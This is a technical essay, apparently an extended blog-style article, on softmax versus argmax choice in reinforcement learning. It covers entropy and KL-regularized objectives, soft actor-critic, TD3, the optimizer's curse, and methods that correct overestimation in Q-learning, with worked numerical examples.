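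Training for reward alone can also produce a soft policy. Müller and Cayci consider natural policy gradient with no entropy bonus and infinitely small steps. After training for a time t, the policy is exactly the optimum of a soft objective with α = 1/t that penalizes moving away from the starting policy. An agent trained only for reward can therefore be as soft as one trained with an explicit bonus, if training stops early. If several policies are tied for best, training approaches the one closest to the starting policy as t grows. For example, if training starts from a uniform policy in a single state with two equally good actions, the policy it approaches splits its choices evenly between them.

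### Staying close to a reference policy

Entropy rewards a policy for being close to uniform. A designer may prefer it to stay close to something more sensible, such as the habits of experienced human drivers. The KL-penalised objective does this by subtracting α times the KL divergence from a *reference policy* π₀:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The same derivation as before, with π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α) in place of exp(Q(a)/α), gives the optimum

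$$p(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\exp(Q(b)/\alpha)}$$

So the best policy is the reference policy reweighted in favour of high scores. When α is very large, it is essentially the reference policy. As α goes to 0, it becomes argmax over the options the reference policy can pick, because an option with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score.

Suppose human drivers take the main road 20% of the time, the canal path 70% and the hill track 10%. With the robot's usual scores and α = 1, the optimal probabilities are 42%, 55% and 3%. The robot takes the main road more than twice as often as the human drivers do, but it still takes the canal path most often.

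With a uniform reference, the KL penalty gives the same choices in a single step as the entropy bonus, because the two objectives differ only by the constant α ln n. Over several steps, the constant matters if different states offer different numbers of actions. With the KL penalty, the room with a million useless buttons has a value of 0 instead of 1.38, so the agent gains nothing by going there.

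A good reference policy also solves the problem of many bad actions. If it gives the one good action a probability of 0.1%, the optimal policy at α = 0.1 picks that action 96% of the time, whether the other 99.9% is spread over a thousand bad actions or a million. This fits Turner's point that most of planning happens before the final choice. The reference policy also handles the canal path that appears on the map twice, if it splits the path's probability between the two entries.

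The extension to many steps works as before. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) defines a Bellman equation that penalizes the agent at each step for the difference between its policy and a baseline policy. Developers use this kind of penalty when they train language models with reinforcement learning.

### Whether sampling is a form of search

The KL-penalised optimum also came up in the comment thread where Dai and Turner had their exchange. Another commenter replied to the one who distinguished sampling plausible plans from searching for the top-scoring one. He wrote that sampling from a conditional distribution is "basically equivalent" to argmax with a penalty for deviating from the model. As proof, he sketched the derivation above, with the model as the reference policy.

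He himself noted that conditioning on an event multiplies each probability by 1 or 0 and then rescales, whereas the KL-penalised optimum multiplies by exp(score / α), which is never zero. But if every plan that meets the condition scores 1 and every other plan scores 0, the optimum converges to the conditional distribution as α goes to 0. Relatedly, Müller and Cayci prove that among all distributions that always satisfy a condition, the conditional distribution is the closest to the original in KL divergence. The distance is −ln P, where P is the original probability of the condition, so it is 6.9 for a condition that one plan in a thousand meets and 46 for a condition that one in 10²⁰ meets.

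The first commenter accepted, at least roughly, that conditioning solves a maximisation problem over distributions. He denied that this makes conditional sampling a maximisation over *samples*, which was the claim he had objected to. He seems right, and the formula shows why. The KL penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_0) = \alpha \sum_a p(a) \ln \pi_0(a) \;+\; \alpha\, \mathrm{Entropy}(p)$$

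The first part is an average over single plans, so a search could penalize each plan for being improbable. The second part is the entropy of the whole distribution, and a single plan's share of it can't be calculated without knowing the rest of the distribution. If you drop the entropy, the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the plan with the highest value of score plus α ln π₀.

The most probable sequence can look completely different from a typical sample. If a coin lands heads with probability 60%, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but a sampler would produce it only about once in 10²² attempts. A typical sample has around 60 heads. The commenter's imagined search for the best 600-token essay has the same problem. He suggested that even a perfect model of language might assign a higher probability to endless repetition than to any particular natural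 essay, because so many natural essays share the probability.

The equivalence still applies to some extent when the condition is extremely improbable, and the commenter who defended it thought these were the interesting cases. The sceptic expected such conditioning mostly to fail or produce nonsense, for the same reasons as the optimizer's curse. The defender agreed that this could happen, but thought such conditioning could also have large and reliable effects on the world if the AI were more capable. The mathematics doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on how accurate the model is for plans to which it assigns almost no probability.

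### Temperature as a price on computation

Apart from speeding up training, one reason to penalize an agent for moving away from a reference policy is that deciding takes effort. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) starts by objecting that the usual theory of rational choice ignores the effort of finding the best action, though a real-world agent can't keep searching forever.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, turn this into a theory. Their example is an antelope that has to choose a direction in which to flee from a predator. By the time it had compared every possible path, the predator would probably have eaten it. They treat a decision as a change from the antelope's prior tendencies to its final choice probabilities, and make three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down the possibilities:

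1. The cost is a number that depends only on the probability of what remains.
2. The cost of narrowing down in two stages is the sum of the costs of the stages.
3. Reaching a less probable result costs more.

The only function that satisfies all three is −α ln(probability), for some positive constant α. Averaging this effort over a decision gives α times the KL divergence from the prior tendencies, so the best trade-off between score and effort is the reweighted reference policy. The temperature now sets how much each unit of information processing counts against the score. At zero temperature the antelope always finds the best path, and at a very high temperature it just follows its instincts.

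One argument for the cost formula comes from physics. To confine a gas molecule to a fraction p of its box at constant temperature, a piston must do work proportional to −ln p. Setting a bit of computer memory to a known value takes at least a corresponding amount of energy.

For the delivery robot, suppose all three routes are equally likely beforehand and α = 1. Always taking the main road earns 10 with a penalty of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, for a net 8.90. Picking a route at random earns 9.03 with no penalty. Softmax earns 9.57 with a penalty of 0.25, for a net 9.32. Under this objective, always taking the best route scores lower than picking one at random.

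Economists have a closely related theory, *rational inattention*. A shopper doesn't know exactly what each product is worth to her, and learning more takes effort in proportion to how much it reduces her uncertainty. If she balances this effort optimally against the benefit of choosing better, her choices follow the reweighted formula, with her average purchasing habits as the reference. She always picks whatever looks best on the information she has, but her choices look random to an observer because that information is incomplete. Softmax can therefore describe an agent that uses argmax on uncertain estimates.

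This argument depends on whether the cost formula suits the agent. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) writes the trade-off with a general processing cost and calls the result "a particular model of bounded rationality", which implies that other models are possible. The formula measures how far the probabilities move, which can be quite different from the work a computer does. For example, once a program has scored its options, choosing by softmax takes slightly more work than picking the best, although the formula gives softmax the lower cost. The physical minimum for energy use doesn't support the formula much either, since real computers use far more.

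The formula fits better when most of the computation goes into considering options. An agent can sample from softmax by drawing options from its reference policy and accepting each with probability exp((score − top score) / α), until it accepts one. This assumes it knows the top score in advance. Lowering the temperature α makes the agent less likely to accept options below the top score, so it considers more options on average. Here, α does control the amount of computation.

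With one good action among a million useless ones, a uniform reference and α = 0.1, this procedure considers about 21,600 options on average and chooses the good action about 2% of the time. But the agent could instead draw 21,600 options and take the best, which would also get the good action about 2% of the time. In this case, limited computation explains why the agent usually misses the best action, but it is not a reason to prefer softmax to argmax over a shortlist.

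## How soft actor-critic works, and what it approximates

The third commenter in the LessWrong exchange offered soft actor-critic as an example of handling uncertainty correctly. A robot choosing among three routes can compute softmax exactly, but a robot choosing a steering angle can't, because there are infinitely many angles and the sum in the softmax formula becomes an integral over a neural network's output. Soft actor-critic instead trains a second network to imitate the softmax distribution.

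*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) then dropped one of its networks and made the temperature adjust automatically. The revised version has an actor, two critics, a slowly changing copy of each critic, and a temperature α.

### One training iteration

Suppose the delivery robot has to choose a steering angle between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). The actor takes the state s and computes the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. The robot draws a number from this Gaussian and squashes it into the allowed range with the tanh function to get the action a. It receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′, and stores the record (s, a, r, s′) in a *replay buffer* with room for a million records. Each update uses 256 records drawn at random from the buffer,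 so the robot can learn from the same experience many times.

The critics come next. For each record, the algorithm computes a target for them:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') \;-\; \alpha \ln \pi_\phi(a' \mid s')\Big)$$

Here a′ is a fresh draw from the current actor in state s′, π_φ(a′ | s′) is the probability density the actor gives it, and θ̄₁ and θ̄₂ are the weights of the slow copies. Entropy is the average of −ln π, so the last term estimates the entropy bonus from a single draw. The algorithm takes the smaller of the two scores because critics tend to overestimate. It then adjusts each critic's weights θᵢ to reduce the squared error:

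$$J_Q(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

For example, suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.2. The slow copies score the next action at 10.3 and 9.8, and the actor gives it a density of 2. The entropy term is −0.2 × ln 2 = −0.14, which is negative because densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1. It would be higher if the actor spread its choices more widely. The target is 1 + 0.99 × (9.8 − 0.14) = 10.56. If the critics currently score the stored action at 10 and 11, moving each a tenth of the way to the target gives 10.06 and 10.96.

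The actor's loss is

$$J_\pi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\alpha \ln \pi_\phi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

where φ stands for the actor's weights and Q is again the smaller of the two critics' scores. By the derivation of the softmax formula, this loss equals α times the KL divergence of the actor from the softmax distribution, minus α ln Z. The integral Z doesn't depend on the actor, so the algorithm can bring the actor closer to softmax without ever computing Z. To find the direction of improvement, it writes the action as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number, and follows the critic's slope at that action.

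Suppose the critic's score for steering angle a is 10 − 2(a − 0.5)². At α = 0.2, the softmax distribution is then a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.22. Suppose the actor has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.3. If we ignore the squashing, the slope of the loss is −1.2 in the mean and 0.53 in the standard deviation. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves the actor's mean to 0.32 and its standard deviation to 0.25, both closer to the softmax values.

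The temperature has its own loss, in which H̄ is a target for the entropy:

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi}\big[-\alpha \ln \pi_\phi(a \mid s) - \alpha \bar{H}\big]$$

α falls when the actor's entropy is above the target and rises when it is below. The usual target is −1 per action dimension, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 18% of the steering range. In the example, the actor's entropy after its update is 0.02, so a step of size 0.01 lowers α from 0.20 to 0.19.

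Finally, the algorithm moves the slow copies 0.5% of the way towards the current critics, and the robot takes its next action.

### Reward scale and automatic temperature

In the first version, the designer set the temperature α by scaling the rewards, since multiplying them by 5 has the same effect as dividing α by 5. For an agent trained only for reward, this scaling doesn't change which policy is best. Haarnoja and colleagues multiplied rewards by 5 for four simulated walking and hopping robots and by 10 or 20 for two versions of a humanoid. With unscaled rewards, the equivalent temperatures are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

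The reward scale strongly affected learning on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to make use of the reward. The robot learned quickly at first with large rewards, but its policy soon became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution because it had stopped exploring.

In the revision, the designer sets a minimum average entropy instead of α, and the algorithm maximizes reward subject to that minimum. α becomes the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the constraint. Because the constraint applies to the average over states, the actor can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where several are about equally good.

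In the steering example, α falls until the actor's standard deviation is 0.089, at α ≈ 0.032. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the critic's curve would be ten times steeper, α would settle at 0.32, and the robot would steer as before. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the automatic version worked well on all their simulated tasks without separate tuning for each.

But neither version sets the temperature by how uncertain the critic is. The target entropy depends only on the number of action dimensions, so it is the same whether the critic was trained on a thousand records or a million. At α = 0.032, if the critic overrates one steering angle by 0.1, the softmax density at that angle is about 23 times too high relative to the others. So the entropy term alone doesn't give the commenter what he wanted from a soft method. The smaller of two critics' scores does respond to uncertainty,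 since it falls when the critics disagree, but a deterministic agent can use that too.

### What the algorithm approximates

The softmax distribution can have several peaks, but a Gaussian has only one. Suppose a bollard stands straight ahead and the robot can pass it on either side. At some temperature, softmax might have two equal peaks, at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The actor does best by choosing one side, because a Gaussian that matches one peak has a KL divergence of about 0.7 from this distribution, while one wide enough to cover both has a divergence of about 3.7. The wide Gaussian puts much of its probability on angles in the middle, where softmax puts almost none.

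If the peaks are equally good, covering only one loses no reward, only an entropy bonus of α ln 2. But if one is better, an actor that starts near the worse peak may stay there, because its updates follow the critic's slope around the actions it samples. Haarnoja and colleagues say one advantage of the maximum-entropy objective is that the policy can capture several good ways of behaving. The objective rewards this, but an actor with a single Gaussian can't do it in any one state.

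A designer can use a more flexible actor. An early version of the published code used a mixture of four Gaussians. A *normalizing flow* passes Gaussian noise through a series of reversible transformations, which can produce several peaks and still give the exact density of every action. The temperature update works for these actors because it needs only the density. Since 2024, researchers have built maximum-entropy agents with *diffusion* actors, which turn noise into an action over many small steps. These can also represent several peaks, but their density is harder to compute, so the entropy term usually has to be approximated.

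No actor can fix errors in the critic, because even a perfect imitation of softmax would be a softmax of estimated scores. Taking the smaller of two scores is meant to reduce overestimation, but Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* that it may cause considerable underestimation. They use a single critic that learns the whole distribution of future returns instead of only the average, and report that it matched or beat the other methods they tested on every benchmark task.

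The convergence proof covers *soft policy iteration*, not the algorithm that people run. Soft policy iteration alternates between two exact steps. The first computes the current policy's soft Q-values, and the second moves the policy, in every state, to the allowed distribution closest to softmax. The new policy's soft Q-values are at least as high as the old one's for every state and action, and they are bounded above, so the process converges to the best allowed policy. If the allowed policies don't include the softmax policy, the process can't converge to softmax.

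The proof also assumes a finite number of actions and a table with an entry for every state and action. With continuous actions, entropy falls towards minus infinity as a Gaussian gets narrower. In practice, soft actor-critic has infinitely many actions, uses networks instead of a table, and takes one small step where the proof requires an exact solution. It therefore implements neither exact softmax nor exact argmax.

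### How DDPG and TD3 differ

Two closely related algorithms approximate argmax in much the same way. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (*DDPG*) in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They wanted to use Q-learning to control simulated robots, but searching for the best action at every step was too slow. Limiting each joint to a few settings didn't help much either, since an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has 2,187 possible actions.

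DDPG trains an actor μ to output a single action with a high score. The actor follows the critic's slope uphill, which finds only a local maximum, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. So DDPG could also get stuck on the wrong side of the bollard. Its critic's target, with primes on Q and μ for the slow copies, is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$$

*TD3*, or twin delayed DDPG, comes from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. Its target is

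$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i\big(s', \mu'(s') + \varepsilon\big)$$

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2, clipped to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Step | DDPG | TD3 | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's output | One action | One action | Mean and standard deviation |
| Randomness while collecting data | Added noise, correlated over time | Added noise, standard deviation 0.1 | The actor's own |
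| Next action in the critic's target | From a slow copy of the actor | From a slow copy, plus noise | Drawn from the current actor |
| Score in the target | One critic's | Smaller of two | Smaller of two |
| Entropy term in the target | No | No | Yes |
| What the actor maximises | The critic's score | The first critic's score | The smaller score plus α times entropy |
| Actor updates | One per critic update | One per two critic updates | One per critic update |
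| Action in tests | Without noise | Without noise | Usually the mean |

The noise in TD3's target addresses a weakness of deterministic actors. If an error gives the critic a narrow peak, a deterministic actor can learn to choose the action at that peak, and the critic then learns from the inflated score. The noise averages the critic's scores over nearby actions, which flattens such peaks. Ball and Roberts (2021) observe in *OffCon³* that soft actor-critic gets this smoothing automatically because its actor is random.

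They also discuss an algorithm halfway between DDPG and soft actor-critic, which learns the actor's standard deviation but has no entropy bonus. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the standard deviation quickly shrank towards zero, so the algorithm effectively became DDPG. This is expected, because near a peak of the critic, noise with standard deviation σ changes the average score by about σ²/2 times the curvature, which is negative there. In the steering example, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the average score by 0.08. An actor trained only for reward therefore learns to remove its noise, unless something else in training preserves it.

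TD3 adds noise with a fixed standard deviation to its actions while collecting data. This noise has an entropy of about −0.88 per action dimension, slightly above soft actor-critic's usual target of −1. So TD3, the "hard" algorithm, explores about as randomly as soft actor-critic, but it can't vary the amount of noise from state to state.

The original papers each reported that their own algorithm beat the other. Fujimoto and colleagues compared TD3 with an early version of soft actor-critic that didn't take the smaller of two critics' scores, and they ran one training update per step instead of the four its designers had used. They noted that a newer version was competitive with TD3 on most tasks. Ball and Roberts gave both algorithms the same network sizes, learning rates and batch sizes, and ran each five times on four tasks. They found no statistically significant difference on two tasks.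 On the other two, soft actor-critic did better on HalfCheetah and TD3 did better on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

### Trained soft, deployed nearly greedy

Haarnoja and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic against a deterministic variant of itself. They ran each version with five random seeds on the harder of their two simulated humanoids, which has 21 action dimensions. Soft actor-critic performed similarly each time, while the deterministic variant's results varied widely. They concluded that a random policy with an entropy bonus can make training much more stable.

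However, the variant differed from soft actor-critic in more than the entropy bonus. It used fixed exploration noise, whereas soft actor-critic learns how much noise to use, and it lacked the first version's separate network for state values. The test therefore can't show how much of the extra stability came from the entropy bonus, and five runs of each version on one task are a small sample. On the other benchmark tasks, the variant performed about as well as soft actor-critic.

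Randomness seems to hurt in deployment. On Ant, Haarnoja and colleagues found that taking the mean of the actor's distribution generally earned more reward than sampling from it, and they recommend making the final policy deterministic for best performance. If the critic's peak has the same shape as in the steering example, sampling from softmax lowers the average score by α/2 for each action dimension, so with 21 similar dimensions the loss is 10.5α at every decision.

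Using the mean action relies on the actor's distribution having a single peak. In the bollard example, the mean of the exact softmax distribution is 0, which steers the robot into the bollard. An operator with a more flexible actor would have to find the distribution's highest peak, or sample several actions and take the one with the highest critic value.

The mean isn't quite the greedy action for reward, either, because the critic's scores account for the robot continuing to act randomly. A robot trained beside a canal learns to stay far enough from the edge to allow for its own random swerves, and it keeps that distance even after the operator turns the randomness off.

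The published scores for soft actor-critic come from tests in which the agent took the mean action, which makes one of the comparisons uneven. Soft Q-learning, an earlier maximum-entropy algorithm from the same group, uses a more flexible network to sample from softmax. It learned more slowly than soft actor-critic and ended with lower scores, but the researchers tested it with its randomness on.

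So although its training is soft, soft actor-critic is usually close to greedy when deployed. An operator normally discards the critics after training, so the deployed robot computes one action from its current state without scoring any options, as a robot trained with TD3 does. A benchmark that compares the two algorithms this way measures which kind of training produces the better deterministic policy, not whether a finished agent should choose by argmax or softmax.

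## Whether argmax selects for noise

The third commenter's main objection to argmax was that it selects for noise. Suppose an agent has 100 plans, each with a true value of 0, and its estimate of each has an independent error from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is about 2.5 on average, so an agent that picks the plan with that estimate expects about 2.5 and gets 0.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The paper is for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several alternatives and rank them. Even if each estimate is right on average, the top one tends to be too high, because an alternative is more likely to rank first when its value is overestimated.

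### Wrong estimates and wrong choices

The agent with 100 worthless plans overestimates the one it picks, but it loses nothing by picking it because the plans are all worth the same, like the delivery robot's three routes. To see how noise affects choices, suppose the true values also vary from plan to plan with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of 100 averages 3.55. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences, so the chosen plan's true value is on average half its estimate. Argmax therefore gets a plan worth about 1.8 on average, while a random pick would average 0.

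Softmax at α = 1 gets slightly less than 1. The curse affects it too, since the plan it picks looks about twice as good as it is. Lowering the temperature brings softmax closer to 1.8 but never above it. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent had no earlier reason to favor any plan, the plan with the highest estimate also has the highest expected value, so no rule can do better on average than picking that plan, given the same information.

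The size of the disappointment is a poor guide to how much a bad choice costs. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, simulated three alternatives with equally spaced true values and a noise of 1. The first three columns below are theirs, and the last follows from the same set-up:

| Gap between neighboring values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best | Average value lost by picking wrongly |
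|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

Disappointment is greatest when the alternatives are equally good, in which case it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. The loss from picking a worse option peaks when the gap in value between the options is about as large as the noise. If the gap is much larger, the agent rarely confuses the options, and if it is much smaller, confusing them hardly matters. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) makes the same point about learning agents.

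### When some estimates are noisier than others

Argmax can choose badly when the noise differs between options. Suppose the values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent estimates plan X at 1.5 with a noise of 0.5, perhaps because it has carried out similar plans before. It estimates an unfamiliar plan, Y, at 4 with a noise of 3.

An estimate of 4 is impressive, but a true value of 4 would be extremely unusual, and an error of that size would not. To take this into account, the agent can multiply each estimate by

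$$\frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

For X this gives 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2, and for Y it gives 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. These are the *posterior means*, the expected true values given the estimates and what the agent knew about plans in general. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls estimates toward the average, and pulls noisy ones the furthest.

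| Rule | Chance of picking Y | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax on raw estimates | 100% | 0.40 |
| Softmax on raw estimates, α = 1 | 92% | 0.46 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.80 |
| Softmax on corrected estimates, α = 1 | 31% | 0.95 |
| Argmax on corrected estimates | 0% | 1.20 |

Softmax on the raw estimates does slightly better than argmax, so the commenter has a point. But a coin toss does much better than either, and raising the temperature can only bring softmax closer to the coin toss, because at any temperature it is still more likely to pick Y. The benefit comes from correcting the estimates, and softmax then loses some of it by picking the worse plan 31% of the time.

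The difference can be larger with more plans. Suppose 50 plans have noise of 0.5 and another 50 have noise of 3. The plan with the highest raw estimate nearly always comes from the noisier group. That estimate averages 7.1, but the plan's true value averages only 0.71. Argmax on the corrected estimates picks a plan worth about 2.0 on average.

Smith and Winkler propose this kind of Bayesian correction and call it "disciplined skepticism". It also removes the disappointment, because a corrected estimate is by definition the average true value of plans with that evidence. In the earlier example with 100 equally noisy plans, the agent would choose the same plan as before, but it would expect 1.8 and get 1.8 on average.

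The agent needs to know how much plans usually vary, and it can often learn this from the estimates. If 100 estimates have a variance of 2 and noise accounts for 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. If the estimates have a variance of only 1, noise explains all of it, and the agent should treat every plan as about average. A *hierarchical* Bayesian analysis estimates the individual values and their overall spread together. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used one, as did an article on decision trees that the blogger co-wrote and published a year after theirs.

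The correction depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own errors. In the example, the agent still picks Y if it believes that Y's noise is below about 1.5. An agent that is overconfident about unfamiliar plans will therefore keep choosing them. The danger is greater if the search finds plans that fool the evaluator. Softmax doesn't avoid this problem, because it applies one temperature to all the plans and so can't account for Y being less certain than X.

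### How overestimation compounds

Q-learning can also spread overestimates from one state to earlier ones. It moves an action's score toward the reward plus the discounted highest score in the next state. If that highest score is too high, the updated score will be too, and it can then become the maximum used to update an earlier state.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect. They assumed that n actions are equally good and that each estimate has an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε. The maximum is then too high by

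$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. With five actions and ε = 0.1, that is only 0.067. If it happens at every step, though, the total excess builds up to γ/(1 − γ) times this amount, which is 0.6 at γ = 0.9 and 6.6 at γ = 0.99.

If all scores were too high by the same amount, the agent would still make the same choices, but Thrun and Schwartz give an example in which overestimation can change them. The agent gets a reward of 1 at a goal and nothing before it, so states should score higher the closer they are to the goal. Each extra step away lowers the score through discounting and raises it through overestimation. With five actions and ε = 0.1, overestimation outweighs discounting once the discount factor γ exceeds 0.9375. States far from the goal then score higher than states next to it, and the agent has no reason to approach the goal.

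Their theory assumes the worst case, in which every action in a state is equally good, but a simulated robot had similar problems. It chose among five moves and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for hitting an obstacle. With the function approximator that worked best, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With another, the learned scores were often too high by 10 or more, although the true total reward could never exceed 1.

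van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), gives a vivid example from roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the agent should walk away. After 100,000 updates of every action, with one common choice of learning rate, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The bets all lead back to the same table, so they inherit the same inflated value. That error cancels when the agent compares red with black, but not when it compares betting with leaving.

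### Correcting the maximum without softening it

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps the argmax. The maximum is too high because the same errors affect both which action scores highest and what its score is, so Double Q-learning learns two sets of Q-values from separate experiences. To update the first set, it finds the top-scoring action in that set and uses that action's score from the second. It updates the second set the same way, with the roles reversed.

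With the 100 plans worth 0, the highest estimate in the first set is still 2.5 by luck, but the second set's estimate for that plan is 0 on average. If the true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, the second set's estimate for the chosen plan averages 1.8, which is also that plan's average true value. The best of the 100 plans is worth about 2.5, so the method underestimates what a perfect chooser could get, although its estimate for the plan it chose is right on average. In the roulette game, double Q-learning got close to the correct values much faster than Q-learning.

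The same effect occurs with neural networks. The *deep Q-network*, or DQN, applies Q-learning to Atari games using only the pictures on the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found that DQN overestimated its scores in all 49 games tested. These games are deterministic, so the errors came from the network's imperfect learning, not from random events.

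Double DQN differs from DQN only in that it picks the next action with the current network and scores it with an older copy that DQN already keeps. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Scores improved in 30 games and fell in 18. In Asterix, DQN's scores dropped just as its estimates began to explode, and Double DQN raised the final result from 70% to 180%. But DQN had played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its scores, which fits the idea that an inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice.

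TD3 and soft actor-critic use the smaller of two critics' scores instead. Suppose a second, independent critic scores plans X and Y with the same amounts of noise as the first. The smaller of the two scores averages 1.1 for X and 0.2 for Y, so a high score that is mostly luck is usually discarded. Y still gets the higher score about 42% of the time, because the second estimate can be lucky too. Real critics also learn from the same records and targets, so they share some errors that taking the smaller score can't remove.

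Duan and colleagues use a single critic that learns the whole distribution of returns. They find that this automatically adjusts the size of the critic's updates, and they argue that it limits how fast overestimation builds up.

### What soft updates add

Soft value updates are an alternative to these methods, but some forms raise the estimate. For the delivery robot at α = 1, the maximum is 10, the softmax average (each score weighted by its softmax probability) is 9.57, and log-sum-exp, which includes the entropy bonus, is 10.42. So the entropy term in soft actor-critic doesn't by itself correct overestimation.

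The softmax average never exceeds the maximum, but it can make learning unstable. If two actions score 10 and 7 and α = 1, their softmax average is 9.86. If the first score then rises by 0.5 and the second falls by 0.5, the average rises to 10.43, a change of 0.57, which is more than either score changed. The ordinary maximum can't change by more than the largest change in any score, which is why value iteration converges.

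Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, built a small decision process in which this matters. At α ≈ 0.06, updates with the softmax average have two different resting points. A learning agent bounced back and forth between them and never settled. They proposed *mellowmax* instead:

$$\alpha \ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_a \exp(Q(a)/\alpha)\Big)$$

Mellowmax is log-sum-exp minus α ln n, which gives 9.32 for the robot's three routes. It lies between the plain average and the maximum, and it never changes by more than the largest change in the scores. On 200 randomly generated decision processes, planning with mellowmax always finished within 1,000 sweeps, while planning with the softmax average failed to do so in eight cases.

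A soft update can reduce noise because it doesn't depend entirely on whichever action happens to look best. Fox and colleagues apply this idea in an algorithm called *G-learning*, which uses the same formula as mellowmax, adapted to costs, but starts with a high temperature and lowers it as data comes in. They argue that averaging all the actions equally undervalues the next state, because a good agent won't choose among them at random, while taking the best-looking action overvalues it when the estimates are noisy. The two errors must therefore cancel at some temperature in between, though the agent doesn't know which.

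In practice they make α inversely proportional to the number of updates. In one test, α was 1 after 10,000 updates and 0.04 after 250,000. They also tried setting the temperature from a running average of the agent's prediction errors, with similar results. This second method is closer to what the third commenter wanted, because the temperature follows the agent's uncertainty, at least roughly.

Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on a grid of 64 squares where the agent often slid off course. When the penalty for each step was also random, G-learning had smaller errors, less bias and a better greedy policy than Q-learning, double Q-learning and three other methods. Even updates that always averaged over random actions beat Q-learning at first, but later fell behind. The comparison may slightly favor G-learning, because its temperature schedule was the best of five from preliminary runs.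 The tasks were also tiny, with a separate table entry for every state and action.

Song, Parr and Carin (2018), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, tried a soft update on a larger scale. The only change they made to DQN was to replace the maximum in its target with the softmax average. While learning, the agents still took the top-scoring action except for a small share of completely random ones, so any improvement came from the value update and not from a softer way of choosing actions.

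With the best of three temperatures, the soft version beat plain DQN on all six Atari games. They also added the softmax average to Double DQN, which already corrects much of the overestimation:

| Game | Maximum | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 10,578 | 11,191 | 11,049 | 12,069 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,294 | 2,546 | 2,566 | 2,492 |
| Breakout | 285 | 304 | 351 | 313 |
| Crazy Climber | 96,373 | 104,049 | 111,111 | 107,405 |
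| Asterix | 5,524 | 6,588 | 10,266 | 3,477 |
| Seaquest | 5,695 | 6,254 | 2,701 | 272 |

A little softness helped in every game, though several of the gains at α = 0.1 were small compared with the variation between the five runs. Too much softness hurt in Seaquest, where the score at α = 1 was less than a twentieth of the score with the maximum. The best temperature differs between games, and anyone who picks it after seeing the scores is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because part of the winning temperature's lead will be luck.

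Song and colleagues prove that the softmax average reduces overestimation at any temperature, but they assume that all actions are equally good. This assumption favors averaging, because the plain average then has no bias. When the actions differ, averaging can make the estimate too low, which they suggest hurt performance on Asterix at α = 1. Unlike Fox and colleagues, they found no benefit from lowering the temperature during training.

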